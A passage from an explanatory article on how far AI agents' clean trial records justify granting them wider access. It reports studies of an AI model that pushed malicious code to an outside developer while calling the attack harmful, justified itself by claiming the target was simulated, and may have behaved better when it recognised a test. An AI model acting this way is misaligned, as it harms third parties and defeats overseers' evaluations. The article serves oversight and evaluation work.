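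After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays with 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section with an instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays, though with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A company that assessed this model's conduct by interview would have learned little from its correct answers about what it would do.

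Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof, although plenty of human developers use them. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found was for the maintainer being simulated. They suspect that training favoured whatever reasoning let the model finish its task, but they lacked the training data to check.

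Anthropic has that data and had looked for such a cause after the earlier incidents. It found biased reasoning in some training runs, but this reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

Anthropic's replays of the AISI run seem at first to conflict with AISI's results. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. In replays from the middle or late part of the attack, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of cases, and in 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real.

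The two sets of results are consistent if timing matters. AISI added its information when the model was about to submit the code, and by then it made little difference. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" had built up. The comparison is loose, because AISI edited the facts the model was given, while Anthropic's early edit changed the model's own reasoning. Still, a company that finds an agent on a harmful course would be wise to stop it and start again instead of adding a correction and letting it continue.

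### Clean records with different causes

AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common this behaviour was. Each gave a model a security challenge and a record of failed attempts to solve it. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and classified the reasons that models gave when they held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
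|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a clean record on delivery. But GPT-5.5's written reasoning mostly described an attack as too difficult, while Opus 5.5's mostly described it as wrong or outside the task. Some transcripts contained a mixture of these reasons, and the written reasoning may be incomplete.

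Promotion usually removes practical barriers that may have kept an agent's record clean. An agent that has never deleted a production database may have held back, or it may have had no credential that allowed the deletion, and its record looks the same in both cases. If it lacked the credential, the record doesn't show how it will behave once it has one.

Another possible explanation for newer models' good results is that they recognized the test. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of its transcripts. The later Anthropic models, which attacked far less, mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether these models have become better behaved or better at recognizing a test. GPT-6 Astra did attack, but it stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its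 tools were fabricated, so its attacks may overstate what it would do to a real target.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's more optimistic view that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. Both explanations could be partly true, and the published results don't distinguish between them. In an earlier, more favourable result, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognized the test.

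### How far tested behaviour carries over

Anthropic's checks before release didn't reveal that Mythos 5 was capable of this kind of misconduct. The company had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of being both real and simulated. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, the review may also have been too short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model went through a 24-hour review before wider use inside Anthropic, and that its most concerning behaviour appeared only in the monitored use that followed.

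A huge record of other work wouldn't have given much warning of the incidents either, because an average over millions of tasks reveals very little about a situation that hardly any of them contained. After the incidents, Anthropic had software scan about 481 million transcripts, from training, evaluations and other sources, for similar cases. The scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions of the worst one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

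Results also vary between tests of the same conduct. In Anthropic's recreation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. The tests differ in their set-up and in what counts as harmful, so neither figure is a fixed rate for the models. In response to the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying it had become less certain.

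Research on training is mixed too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. But training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits.

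Mythos 5 may be another case of training that didn't carry over. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have worked less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. That would explain why it called the attack harmful when asked but continued it anyway. They would need details of the training to confirm this.

Some training seems to carry over to new kinds of cases and some doesn't, and an employer can't tell which has happened from a good score on the kind of case a model trained on. This is a reason to keep some trial tasks private and to draw them from the employer's own work, which the vendor is unlikely to have trained on.

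### What a clean record supports

A clean record is good evidence that the same agent will keep behaving well on the same kind of task, with the same access and the same checks. Every promotion changes at least one of these. A company can limit the uncertainty by changing one at a time. For example, a company that relaxes review first and grants new access a month later is more likely to know which change was responsible if the agent's conduct gets worse.

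The trial should also include tasks that the agent can't complete by permitted means. For example, a library update might break a test that the agent can only make pass by weakening it. The agent succeeds if it reports the problem and stops. Real tasks that engineers once gave up on are better than invented ones, because an agent is less likely to recognize them as tests of its conduct.

With these precautions, a record can justify letting an agent merge changes that someone can easily reverse. Besides the irreversible actions that always need approval, a few other rights shouldn't rest on a record alone:

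| Right | Why a clean record isn't enough | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing software to customers | One bad release can do more harm than years of good ones prevented | A second person who checks every release |
| Changing the tests or logs that judge its own work | Misuse could also destroy the evidence of misuse | Keep this right with people |
| Contacting people outside the company | Outsiders never agreed to take part in the trial, and the agent may have had no chance to misbehave towards them | A list of permitted recipients, and a person who approves anything else |
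| Granting access to other agents | One wrong decision can spread to agents with no record at all | A person's approval for each grant |

Checks on the agent's actions should continue after promotion. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour seen in its own incidents. Such monitoring doesn't depend on whether the agent behaved well during its trial out of restraint, for lack of opportunity or because it suspected somebody was watching.
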